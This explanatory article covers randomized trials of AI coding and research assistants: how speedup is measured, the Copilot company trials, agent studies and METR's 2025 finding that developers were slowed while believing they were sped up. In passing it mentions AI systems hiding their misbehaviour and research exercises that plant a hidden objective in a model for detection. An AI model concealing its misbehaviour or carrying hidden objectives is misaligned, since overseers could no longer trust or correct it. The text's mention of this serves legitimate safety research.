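# Randomized controlled trials of AI assistance on researcher productivity

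## How a productivity trial works

In a randomized controlled trial of AI assistance, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system, then compare how long the work takes or how much gets done. In some trials, they randomly assign tasks instead of people, or compare two AI models. Most trials have studied programmers, and a few have studied scientists. *Uplift* is the general term for how much AI improves a person's performance, in speed, output or value. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such studies, and they call the term a misnomer because some trials find no improvement.

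Trials of this kind could help to settle whether AI speeds up research on making models safe as much as it speeds up research on making them more capable. The answer matters because the order in which things arrive matters. Take an invented case: a dangerous capability and the safeguard against it are each two years of work away. If AI makes capability work three times as fast and safety work one and a half times as fast, the capability arrives after 8 months and the safeguard after 16. (Real research also waits for computing power, so a faster researcher does not make the whole field faster in proportion.)

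Capability work seems to be getting faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the AI company Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, probably mostly because of AI. There is no such estimate for safety work. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) write that it is unclear whether productivity gains differ between safety teams and other teams. They suspect that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, for instance when an AI system hides its misbehaviour. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* partly answers this by arguing that trouble in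 judging research output can slow the automation of capabilities research too. Both points are plausible, but neither is quantified. Chan and colleagues therefore propose, among other measures, randomized trials on both sorts of task, and warn that these take much more effort than surveys or benchmarks.

### Why researchers assign by chance

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is simpler than running a randomized trial, but the results are harder to interpret. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that heavier users of AI reported larger gains. This may be because AI helps those who use it, because people use AI more when it suits their work, or because enthusiasts both use it more and rate it more generously. An analyst can adjust only for the differences that somebody recorded.

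Every task has two possible completion times, one with AI and one without, but nobody can observe both because a person can do a task for the first time only once. Researchers therefore flip a coin to decide whether each task is done with AI. The flip doesn't depend on the task's difficulty or the person's skill, so over enough flips the two groups of tasks are similar on average, even in ways that nobody measured. Any difference in time beyond what chance would produce then comes from the AI.

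Suppose eight researchers each list five tasks they already plan to do, forty in all. A coin flip for each task determines whether AI is allowed, and twenty tasks end up in each group. These groups are the *arms* of the trial. The *unit of randomization*, which is what gets randomly assigned to an arm, is the task. The *endpoint*, the outcome chosen in advance for comparing the arms, is the number of hours until a task is complete. The trial also needs a rule for tasks still unfinished when it stops.

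Fixing the endpoint and the tasks beforehand helps keep AI use from distorting the measurement. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier studies that counted lines of code or submitted changes. With AI, a programmer may write longer code that does the same thing, or split one change into three, which raises the count without any more work getting done. In their own trial, developers described each task before randomization.

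Suppose that on four of the twenty AI-allowed tasks the researcher never opens the AI tool. The analyst still counts those four in the AI-allowed arm, where chance put them. Dropping them or moving them to the other arm would undo the randomization, because people skip AI for reasons related to the task, such as when it is a five-minute fix or so odd that explaining it to a model would take all morning. The result is the *intention-to-treat effect*, the effect of being allowed to use AI, whether or not people use it. Becker and colleagues allowed their developers to work without AI whenever they expected no help from it, and in the screen recordings they labelled from AI-allowed tasks, developers did not prompt a model 16.4% of the time. Non-use dilutes the effect. If AI doubles the speed on half the tasks and goes unused on the other half, the intention-to-treat estimate is a speedup of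 about 1.4 times. That is still the right figure for a manager who can give people access to AI but cannot make them use it well.

### Which quantity the trial estimates

The *estimand* is the exact quantity a trial sets out to estimate, defined by the people, the tasks and the alternative to which AI is compared. People skip defining it more often than they should, and the choice can change the result severalfold. METR separates uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value. These differ when there is what economists call substitution, where people change what they do because AI has made some tasks easier.

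METR's survey report gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that the project hardly needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her usual weekly work takes 40 hours by hand and 32 with AI, and that she spends the 8 hours saved on dashboards that would have taken 80 hours by hand. AI has made her 1.25 times as fast on her old tasks (40/32) and 3 times as fast on all the tasks she now does (120/40). The value of her week's work has risen by the value of the dashboards, which may be close to zero. All three measures are correct, so a figure for "uplift" is of little use unless readers know which quantity it estimates.

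A trial also needs to state what the control group can use instead of the AI tool. "Without AI" might mean with a search engine, a colleague's help or last year's model, and the same tool will look better against some of these than against others.

### Speedup as a ratio

From here on, speedup means one thing:

speedup = time needed without AI ÷ time needed with AI

A speedup of 2 means working twice as fast, 1 means no change, and anything below 1 means working slower. Published figures come in several other forms. Becker and colleagues report the percentage change in time, and acknowledge in a footnote that calling this a speedup is "a mild abuse of language" because the word properly refers to a rate. Speedup is 1 divided by the time ratio, so their headline result, that tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, is a speedup of 1/1.19 = 0.84. A follow-up by METR (2026) reports "a speedup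 of -18%" for returning developers and -4% for new ones, where the minus sign means less time, but METR considers these figures unreliable.

| As reported | Time with AI ÷ time without | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks take twice as long | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Tasks take 19% longer | 1.19 | 0.84 |
| Tasks take 4% less time | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Tasks take 18% less time | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| Tasks take half the time | 0.50 | 2.00 |

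The phrase "50% faster" is ambiguous because some writers mean half the time (a speedup of 2) and others mean one and a half times the rate (a speedup of 1.5). When both arms have AI, the speedup compares two models, so it is relative to the weaker model and not to unaided work.

Productivity trials compare completion times as ratios rather than hours saved because research tasks run from minutes to weeks, and an average of hours saved would mostly reflect the few longest. A ratio gives a one-hour task and a forty-hour task equal weight. But averaging ratios directly can produce contradictory results. Suppose AI halves the time on one task and doubles it on another. The time ratios (time with AI divided by time without) are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, so AI seems to make people slower. The speedups (time without AI divided by time with) are 2 and 0.5, which also average 1.25, so AI seems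 to make them faster. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios avoids this contradiction. The natural logs of 2 and 0.5 are +0.69 and −0.69, which average zero, equivalent to a speedup of exactly 1, or no change.

Analysts therefore work with the logarithm of each completion time. Becker and colleagues fit the model

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's own forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the leftover scatter. The coefficient β is the difference AI makes on the log scale, so e^β is the time ratio, and the speedup is e^(−β). The forecast is there to soak up differences in difficulty. It introduces no bias, because developers made it before the coin flip.

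β can be converted to a ratio of average times only if the scatter is the same in both arms. AI might widen the scatter by speeding up most tasks but leading people badly astray on a few. In the invented trial, say the typical task takes 6 hours without AI and 4 with it, a speedup of 1.5. If the log times followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7 without AI and 1.0 with it, the speedup in total hours would be only about 1.16. Someone who wants to know about a typical task would therefore want a different estimand from someone who pays for all the hours.

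### How sure the answer is

Forty tasks leave a lot to luck. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range computed by a method that, over many repetitions of the trial, would catch the true value 95% of the time. Let the log times in both arms have a standard deviation of 0.7, so that about two thirds of tasks take between half and twice the typical time. The standard error of the difference between the arms is then 0.7 × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 0.22. The log of 1.5 is 0.41, and 0.41 ± 1.96 × 0.22 runs from −0.03 to 0.84. Converted back, the speedup lies between 0.97 and 2.3. AI may have done nothing, or it may have more than doubled the pace. With 160 tasks the interval would narrow to between 1.2 and 1.9. (When an interval for the change in time becomes an interval for speedup, its ends swap places: +2% to +39% becomes 0.72 to 0.98.)

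The precision of the estimate depends heavily on whether the trial randomizes tasks or people. Suppose half of the variance in those log times comes from some researchers being quicker than others. Randomizing tasks lets the analyst compare each researcher's AI tasks with the same researcher's other tasks, which narrows the interval to roughly 1.1 to 2.0. Randomizing people, with four in each arm, widens it to roughly 0.7 to 3.2, because one fast researcher can shift the average for a whole arm. METR notes this loss of precision in its plans for future trials. But randomizing people avoids another problem, which is that someone who uses AI on one task may apply what she learned to a later task without it. It is also the natural choice when each person does a single task. In one such trial, *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) assigned 96 Google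 engineers either to use three AI coding features or to work without them.

A trial's confidence interval does not account for the chance that other people, doing other tasks, would get a different result. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* attempts to estimate this variation for the trial by Becker and colleagues. If effects varied among such trials as much as they do among medical and economic trials, 95% of repetitions would fall between a 55% cut in time and a 193% increase, which correspond to speedup factors of 2.2 and 0.34. This assumption may be too pessimistic.

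### Who knows which arm is which

A drug trial can use a placebo to keep patients from knowing whether they received the drug. Paskov and colleagues report that hiding the AI from participants is often infeasible, because using it is conscious and central to the task. Part of any measured effect may therefore come from participants' expectations. Someone who believes in the tool may work harder with it or be less motivated without it. Whether to count that as an error or as part of ordinary AI use depends on the estimand.

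Researchers can hide the assignment from the graders who judge the finished work and from the analysts who handle the data. They can remove names, chat logs and remarks about how someone produced the work, and put every submission into one format. Graders may still be able to guess the assignment from the work itself. Becker and colleagues found 47% more lines of code per forecast hour on AI-allowed tasks, a difference that an alert grader could learn to spot. This matters more when the endpoint depends heavily on someone's opinion, and the degree of dependence varies between kinds of research.

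### Three kinds of work

*ML engineering work* means building systems that train and run models, and making those systems faster. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active human time (time a person spends working, excluding time when only the computer is busy) to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an existing model to a purpose. Once the organisers have fixed what the script must still produce, they can score the work at any hour by timing the script, and they can set a target run time that counts as finishing the task.

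*Interpretability work* means finding out which internal processes of a model produce its behaviour. In a typical task, a model might give the right answer to a sum until the user suggests a wrong one, and then agree with the user. The researcher compares the model's internal activity in the two cases, picks out a component that seems responsible, switches it off and checks whether the model still agrees with the wrong answer. Even if the model stops agreeing on most of the examples, the component may be only part of the mechanism, or it may do something else that happens to matter for sums. Another day of checks could overturn the explanation, and the task has no defined point at which to stop checking. Ordinary interpretability work has no known answer to compare results against, but researchers can build a version that does. Chan and colleagues mention exercises in which one team plants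 a hidden objective in a model and another tries to detect it.

*Evaluation work* means designing and checking tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Someone testing whether a model conceals its own mistakes has to write the situations, run them, decide what counts as concealment and make sure that a bad score reflects concealment and not confusion. The test may be worthless even if its code runs perfectly within hours. For the capability report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR asked AI models to design a new evaluation, and METR researchers scored the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models were the designers here, and a person working with them might do much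 better. But expert judgement was the only means of grading the work.

The contrast has exceptions. Choosing which training idea to pursue is capabilities research, and it is about as hard to score as an evaluation design. An interpretability researcher who needs a faster script for recording a model's activity has a task with a clear end that can be timed. So a trial that compared speedup on the fine-tuning script with speedup on the agreeable model would vary both the field and how clearly the task's end is defined, and researchers could not tell which one caused a difference.

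## Trials of coding assistants on set tasks and inside companies

Programming suits productivity trials because automated tests can show when a task is finished, and companies already keep records of the code their developers complete. Some researchers time everyone on the same short task. Others give an AI assistant to randomly chosen developers in a company and count what they produce over several months. The best-known results date from 2022 to 2024, when most assistants suggested a few lines of code at a time, so they are weak evidence of how much current assistants help.

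### One task for everyone

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial run in May and June 2022 with 95 freelance programmers hired through Upwork. The researchers randomly assigned 45 to use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, and 50 to work without it, though the control group could use web search and the programming forum Stack Overflow. Everyone had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that reads a request for a page and returns either the page or an error code. Each participant was timed from opening a personal copy of the starter code until the program first passed twelve automated tests, which participants could see but not change. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

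Those who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without, which is 55.8% less time, or a speedup of 2.3. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved ran from 21% to 89%, or a speedup of 1.3 to 9. People have usually quoted the 55.8% figure without the interval. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, it became the most-repeated productivity number in the literature the review covers.

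The averages leave out 25 people who did not complete the task and the survey, 10 of the 45 with Copilot and 15 of the 50 without. An unfinished task is *censored*, meaning that observation stopped early and the researcher knows only that the task would have taken longer than the time observed. Dropping such tasks undoes the randomization. If the missing people were slow, leaving them out probably made Copilot look less useful than it was, because more of them were in the control group. If some Copilot users gave up after an hour of bad suggestions, leaving them out made it look more useful, and the completion times can't show which happened.

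Peng and colleagues measured code quality only by the twelve tests, and they paid participants to hurry. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which makes Copilot. When asked to guess the gain, Copilot users guessed 35% on average, well below the measured effect. The control group, who had only watched a one-minute demonstration, gave the same average, so the users' guess may have had little to do with their own experience.

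*How much does AI impact development speed?* reports a trial that researchers at Google ran in the summer of 2024, using a harder task based on the web server one. Each engineer received ten files with 474 lines of unfamiliar code and had to add a service that logs messages from a made-up product, update the tests and get everything to pass. The AI features completed lines of code, adapted pasted code to its new surroundings and turned written requests into edits. All participants had training in these features before the researchers assigned them to an arm, so the arms did not differ in training. Of the 96 participants, 93 finished, which avoids most of the problems that dropouts cause.

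The average time was 96 minutes with AI and 114 without. A simple comparison of the log times gave p = 0.038, meaning that if AI had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about 4% of trials. But the AI arm happened to contain a larger share of people who coded for at least five hours a day (44% against 28%), and such people were faster anyway. Adjusting for this and other differences between developers gave an estimated 21% cut in time, or a speedup of 1.27 (interval 0.97 to 1.67), with p = 0.086. Crossing the conventional 5% threshold matters less than it may seem, because on either analysis the features probably helped, and the gain in speed could have been anything from roughly nothing to two thirds.

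The average times alone give a speedup factor of only 1.19. Times varied more in the AI arm, with a standard deviation of about 64 minutes against 55 in the control arm, so AI may have sped up the typical engineer by more than this.

The speedup was much larger among the freelancers. Google's researchers think the most likely reason is that people on Upwork vary more in experience than Google employees do. The tools and tasks also differed, and the two confidence intervals overlap, so chance could account for part of the gap.

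The main weakness of both trials is that each used a single task, which adding participants would not fix. If AI triples the speed of some programming tasks and slows others down, a trial with one task measures only one point in that range. The tasks also had to fit into a few hours, come with full instructions and end when the tests passed. The trials therefore provide little evidence about finding out what somebody wants, reading code that a colleague wrote years ago, and repairing things that passed their tests, which take up much of the time in a programming job.

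### Speed and understanding

Completion times also don't measure what a person learns from the task. Shen and Tamkin (2026) measured both in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a trial Anthropic published in January 2026. They recruited 52 programmers, mostly junior, who used Python every week but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several operations at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group had a side-panel AI assistant that could see their code and write a correct solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

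The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the other group (p = 0.01), and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The AI group took about 23 minutes on the task and the other group about 25. This speedup of roughly 1.09 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

The gain was small partly because talking to the assistant took time. Anthropic reports that several participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. Four people who handed over all the coding were the quickest, averaging 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Another four, who kept asking the assistant to find and fix their errors, took 31 minutes and scored 24%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the differences may reflect who they were rather than how they used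 the AI.

This is weak evidence about how much AI speeds up programming in general. The participants were learning something new, and they knew a quiz was coming, which may have led some of them to read code they would otherwise have accepted unread. Anthropic expects larger gains on familiar or repetitive work. The quiz result is more informative, although the quiz came straight after the task and nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted. Not understanding the code does no harm if the script will be used only once, but someone who has to maintain it for a year could lose many times the two minutes saved.

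### Assistants inside companies

To measure the effect on a job, researchers have to let people do their jobs. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed three trials that companies ran on their own developers in 2022 and 2023. Microsoft and the consulting firm Accenture gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers or teams and withheld it from the rest, for about eight months at Microsoft and five at Accenture. An electronics manufacturer, which the researchers do not name, gave it to everyone but randomized the date, so that some teams had it six weeks before others. (In a different approach, Becker and colleagues randomized individual tasks that developers had picked from their own work.)

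The main outcome was the number of pull requests a developer completed each week. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before accepting it. Among developers who started using Copilot because they had access to it, the pooled estimate is a 26% increase (standard error 10.3 percentage points).

| Company | Developers analysed | Change in weekly pull requests | Standard error | 95% interval |
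|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | +27% | 13 | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | 316 | +18% | 19 | −19% to +55% |
| Manufacturer | 3,030 | +54% | 43 | −30% to +138% |
| Pooled | 4,867 | +26% | 10 | +6% to +46% |

The evidence is weaker than the total of 4,867 developers suggests. Cui and colleagues weight each company by the precision of its estimate, and the standard errors above give Microsoft about 64% of the weight in the pooled figure. The manufacturer gets 6%, despite having most of the developers, because its early and late groups differed in access for only a few weeks. The pull request counts are also very uneven. Developers at Microsoft completed none in 63% of the weeks on record, while one developer's count for a single week was 892.

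Accenture abandoned a fourth trial in 2023 after laying off 42% of the participants, and nobody had recorded when the control group began using Copilot. Using assumed dates, the estimate is 39% fewer pull requests, with a standard error of 37. Including this trial lowers the pooled increase to 21%. It was the only one of the four with a negative estimate, and Cui and colleagues deserve credit for reporting all of this in an appendix.

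### Correcting for people who ignore their assignment

Two weeks into the Microsoft trial, only 8.5% of the developers with access to Copilot had signed up for it. Reminder emails five months later raised this to 42.5%. A few people in the control group also got access because they were working on related products. Researchers call it *imperfect compliance* when people's use of a tool doesn't match their assignment.

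The intention-to-treat effect measures what a company gains by offering access. The effect of using the tool is harder to estimate because people chose whether to use it. Economists address this with an *instrumental variable*, something that changes whether people use the tool but has no other connection with their output. Random assignment can serve as the instrumental variable.

A hypothetical company gives half of its 200 developers access to an assistant. Over three months, the 100 developers in the control arm complete an average of 10 pull requests each, or 1,000 in all. The 100 given access complete 1,060, so assignment raises output by 6%. Forty of those given access use the assistant, as do ten in the control arm who obtain it another way, so assignment raises use by 30 percentage points.

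Because chance formed the arms, each should contain about ten people who would use the assistant whatever their assignment and about sixty who would not use it even with access. Assignment makes no difference to what these seventy do. The 60 extra pull requests must then come from the remaining thirty, at two each, which is 20% of an average developer's output:

effect of use = effect of assignment on output ÷ effect of assignment on use = 6% ÷ 0.30 = 20%

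This calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Chance decided the assignment, and assignment changed use by a fair amount. Dividing by a number close to zero gives wild results.
- Assignment affected output only through use of the tool. Accenture is a doubtful case, since developers with access also got a training session, and managers encouraged them to take up Copilot. If the attention alone led people to submit more pull requests, the formula credits Copilot with the increase.
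- Nobody did the reverse of their assignment, using the tool only because the company had withheld it.
- One person's access did not change another person's output. If Copilot users send their colleagues in the control arm more code to review, those colleagues get less done, and the gap between the arms overstates the benefit. Microsoft assigned many developers by team, which probably contains some of this.

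Even when the assumptions hold, the estimate applies only to the thirty people whose use of the assistant depended on their assignment. The sixty who ignored it might have gained less from it, or more. The percentage is also calculated from the average developer's output. Two extra pull requests are a 20% gain on an average of ten, but if those thirty people would otherwise have completed five each, the gain for them would be 40%. Cui and colleagues also express their effects as a percentage of the control group's average.

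The correction divides both the estimate and its uncertainty by a fraction, which enlarges both, so it adds no evidence. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, assignment to Copilot raised pull requests by 3.9%, with a standard error of 3.8. The corrected effect of using Copilot is 22.2%, with a standard error of 22.0. Both estimates are about one standard error from zero, so neither rules out that Copilot had no effect.

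Cui and colleagues reached a more precise estimate of 26% by including later months, when the control group also had access, and by giving more weight to weeks in which the two arms differed most in their use of Copilot. This is a sensible way to use the data, but the companies had not registered an analysis plan before the trials, and without the weights the pooled increase is 19% with a standard error of 15 percentage points. If Copilot's effect changed over time, the weights also change which average effect is being estimated. Copilot probably raised the number of pull requests among its users, but the 26% figure depends on how the analysts weighted the weeks.

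Differences by seniority, which Cui and colleagues could study only at Microsoft, are even less certain. Junior developers who took up Copilot completed 40% more pull requests and senior developers 7% more, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Other measures of activity show the same pattern. Without the weights, the estimates are +26% for juniors and −20% for seniors. The estimate is higher for juniors either way, but whether Copilot helped or hindered seniors depends on the weighting. In Google's trial, senior engineers seemed to gain slightly more from AI than junior ones, though that difference was well within the range of chance.

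### What a count of pull requests misses

The 26% and the 55.8% from the web server task measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that most of the benefit disappears in real work. Suppose a developer spends half her hours writing code and the other half on the meetings, reviews and testing that go with each pull request. If AI makes the coding 1.7 times as fast and changes nothing else, she completes only 1.26 times as many pull requests.

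Splitting the same work into pull requests about a fifth smaller could also produce the whole 26% increase. Cui and colleagues argue that pull requests stay fairly stable in size within a company because custom determines it. That was a reasonable assumption before AI, but an assistant that makes small changes easy could alter the custom. The count could also understate the gain in productivity, because it leaves out any saved time that a developer spends designing something more carefully.

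The results on code quality were mixed. At Microsoft, reviewers' approval rate rose by about 10%, and there was no clear sign of worse code. At Accenture, developers with Copilot built their programs (turned the code into something that runs) almost twice as often, but the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%. They may have been accepting suggestions and running the program to see whether it worked. If the number of builds had been the main outcome, the result would have looked like a very large gain.

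Evidence from outside randomized trials suggests that coding activity can grow more than the output of finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They estimated that commits, the saved changes that make up a pull request, rose by 40% with autocomplete tools and by a cumulative 180% once developers had autonomous agents. The gains in released software were much smaller. In app marketplaces, they found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage. Code review can be one bottleneck. At the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), demand for reviews outgrew the capacity to do them.

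Researchers have not agreed on a better measure. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviewed studies of coding assistants and counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, of which a single study typically used about five. Two trials of the same tool can therefore easily reach different conclusions without either being wrong.

### Trials of coding agents

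A coding agent takes a written request and edits the files itself, often running the program and correcting its own errors. The person mostly gives instructions and checks the result. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reviews the main productivity studies and classifies them all as tests of the older completion and chat tools. Trials of agents have since begun to appear, but they are small or have not yet published results.

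RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?* summarizes a trial by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and All Hands AI, the company that develops the agent OpenHands. Twenty experienced Copilot users each solved tasks with Copilot and with OpenHands, in random order. They completed 60% of tasks correctly with OpenHands and 25% with Copilot (p = 0.02). Among people who completed a task correctly, OpenHands roughly halved active time. That comparison probably understates the benefit, because OpenHands's successes include tasks that nobody completed with Copilot. Both gains are relative to Copilot, not unaided work.

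*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial of what happens after the agent has done its job. Computer science students had 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half the design resembles the Copilot trials, with one task scored against a hidden list of 15 requirements. But the control group had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines. The researchers chose this over a ban on AI because participants in such studies often break the ban. The agent and the chatbot both ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The analysis covers 54 students and excludes five people who failed attention checks.

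Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. Everyone then had 20 minutes to add features using only the restricted chatbot. The former agent users did only slightly better at this, even though they started from better programs. When the researchers compared students whose first versions were equally good, the former agent users did worse. This fits the idea that poor understanding held them back, but it is weaker evidence than the other results. Being assigned the agent affected the quality of the first version, so a student who needed the agent to reach a given quality may be less skilled than one who reached it with little help.

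By far the largest trial of this kind took place in August 2026. In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, Bennett and colleagues (2026) registered a one-day experiment at an Indian IT company and randomized 6,806 employees to no AI, GitHub Copilot with Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku, or Copilot with a choice of Haiku and the stronger Sonnet and Opus. Participants had three and a half hours for each of two blocks of seven programming tasks. Half of the work came as formal specifications and half as transcripts of interviews with a non-technical colleague explaining what she needs, a part of the job that the web server task left out.

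The design addresses several problems in the earlier trials. The tasks come from software whose code the company never published, so it cannot have been in the models' training data. The company removed everyone's existing AI tools beforehand, which should limit unauthorized use. The researchers expected only about 5,000 people to turn up, but participants learned their arm when they first logged in, so their assignment could not affect whether they came. The researchers also ran the models on every task without a human, to see what the person adds.

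Other design choices limit how widely the results will apply. The researchers removed any task that the strongest model solved on its first attempt when given the formal specification, so the trial leaves out work on which AI may save the most time. They also assigned staff who don't normally code only to the AI arms, and assumed they would score zero without AI. For this group, the measured benefit of having AI at all will depend on that assumption rather than on a comparison between people.

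The registry entry gives no results. The endpoint is the share of points a participant earns in each block, so the results will be scores rather than times. This handles unfinished tasks well, because they earn fewer points. But a score does not convert directly into a speedup. Someone who earns 60% of the points when a colleague earns 40% has not necessarily worked 1.5 times as fast, since people can do the easy tasks first and the remaining points may take longer to earn.

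## METR's 2025 trial with experienced open-source developers

Between February and June 2025, Becker and colleagues at METR timed 16 developers as they completed 246 tasks they had already planned to do on their own open-source projects. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Timing planned work avoided the problems of the set-task trials, which used programs nobody needed, and the company trials, which counted pull requests even though their size can change. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

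### From a list of issues to a completion time

Becker and colleagues looked for regular contributors to large, popular projects. Of the 51 who filled in a first survey, about 20 had enough history with their project and enough time to take part. The 16 in the final analysis had worked on their repository (a project's shared store of code) for five years on average. The repositories included the machine-learning library scikit-learn and the main Haskell compiler. On average, they were about ten years old and had about 1.1 million lines of code.

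Each developer went through the same steps:

1. List real issues, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split large ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible.
2. Forecast how long each issue would take with AI and without it.
3. Receive the list back with each issue marked AI-allowed or AI-disallowed, according to a simulated coin flip.
4. Work through the issues in any order while recording the screen.
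5. Submit each change as a pull request, which another developer on the project would normally review, and make any corrections.
6. Report the active hours spent before and after the review. Their sum is the endpoint.

One task was to fix a function that splits text into sentences, because it counted every extra exclamation mark as a separate sentence. The developer forecast that the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The task was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and it took 24 minutes, with no corrections after review.

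On AI-allowed tasks, developers could use any AI tools or none. Becker and colleagues gave them subscriptions to Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and coding agent, and trained them in its basic use on a half-hour call. The developers mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were near the frontier at the time. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI, including autocomplete based on a language model. They could still use search engines, although some use AI internally.

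Developers earned $150 an hour. A bonus per finished task would have given them a reason to split their work into smaller pieces or lower their standards. Hourly pay avoided this, but unlike the freelancers in the web server trial, the developers had no financial reason to hurry.

Developers may misreport their hours, so the researchers repeated the analysis using the length of the screen recordings. This gave a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the reported hours for the same tasks, so misreporting is unlikely to explain the result.

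### Why every developer worked in both arms

Because the trial randomized tasks rather than developers, every developer contributed to both arms, and differences in speed between developers had little effect on the comparison. The number of tasks per developer ranged from 2 to 28.

The researchers' regression accounts for whether AI was allowed on each task and for the developer's forecast of how long the task would take without it. The tasks ranged from minutes to hours, and without the forecast, all of that variation would be left unexplained and would widen the confidence interval around the effect of AI. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual times. If the logarithms correlate about as strongly, the forecast explains 0.59², or 35%, of the variance. This narrows the interval to √0.65, or 81%, of the width it would have without the forecast, about the same gain in precision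 as adding 50% more tasks.

The regression also uses the forecasts to adjust for chance differences in task difficulty between the two arms. Tasks in the AI-allowed arm were forecast to take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 in the other arm. Before any adjustment, the AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer on average. If actual times rise in proportion to forecasts, adjusting for the difference in difficulty alone reduces this to about 22%, which is close to the regression's estimate of 19%.

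Becker and colleagues found that separate regression terms for each developer's speed explained little once the forecast was included, probably because developers take their own speed into account when they forecast.

The design has a weakness in step 4, where developers chose the order of their tasks after seeing the assignments. A developer who did the AI-disallowed tasks when fresh and the AI-allowed tasks when tired would make AI look slower than it is. Nobody reported doing this, but the researchers could not rule it out because they could not observe the developers' whole working day.

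### Measured and perceived speedup

METR gives the 95% confidence interval for the change in time as +2% to +39%. Everyone whom the researchers asked had expected a change in the other direction, on average:

| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% | 1.64 |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers, forecast before the tasks | −24% | 1.32 |
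| Developers, estimate after the study | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured in the trial | +19% | 0.84 |

The outside experts had read a detailed description of the trial and could earn $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast. In the forecasts that Becker and colleagues report, none of the machine-learning experts predicted a slowdown. The economists' forecasts varied more, from 80% less time to 82% more.

The evidence that developers overestimated AI's benefit is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. On the log scale, the measured effect is about 2.2 standard errors from zero, so a somewhat different draw of tasks could have produced an interval that included no effect. The measured effect is about five standard errors from the developers' estimate of 20% less time, ignoring the uncertainty in that estimate. METR (2025) says it considered a headline about overestimation instead of slowdown,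 because the evidence for overestimation was stronger and the finding seemed more likely to hold elsewhere. It kept the slowdown in the headline because many of its researchers thought AI was advancing quickly, and playing down a result that conflicted with this view would have been misleading if the view was wrong.

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones and knew roughly which tasks suited AI, but they misjudged how much time it would save overall. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they forecast the largest savings, a third of the time or more, and the slowdown grew steadily as the forecast saving fell.

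The estimate afterwards was hard to make because each developer gave a single number for the whole study and had to compare the AI-allowed tasks with how long the same tasks would have taken without AI, which nobody had observed. Work that takes less effort may also feel faster. One developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort". The maintainer of jsdom, a web browser engine written in JavaScript, found it more engaging to steer an agent through a batch of similar tests than to type them out, although he did not think it was faster.

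The developers estimated their speedup at 1.25, about 1.5 times the measured 0.84. If people misjudge their speedup by this much, surveys cannot settle whether AI helps safety research as much as capability research. The error would cancel out in a comparison if it were the same size in both fields, but it may differ. Suppose the true speedup is 1.2 everywhere, but ML engineers overestimate theirs by a factor of 1.5 and interpretability researchers by a factor of 1.2. A survey would then find speedups of 1.8 and 1.44, and AI would wrongly appear to help ML engineers more.

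### Possible causes of the slowdown

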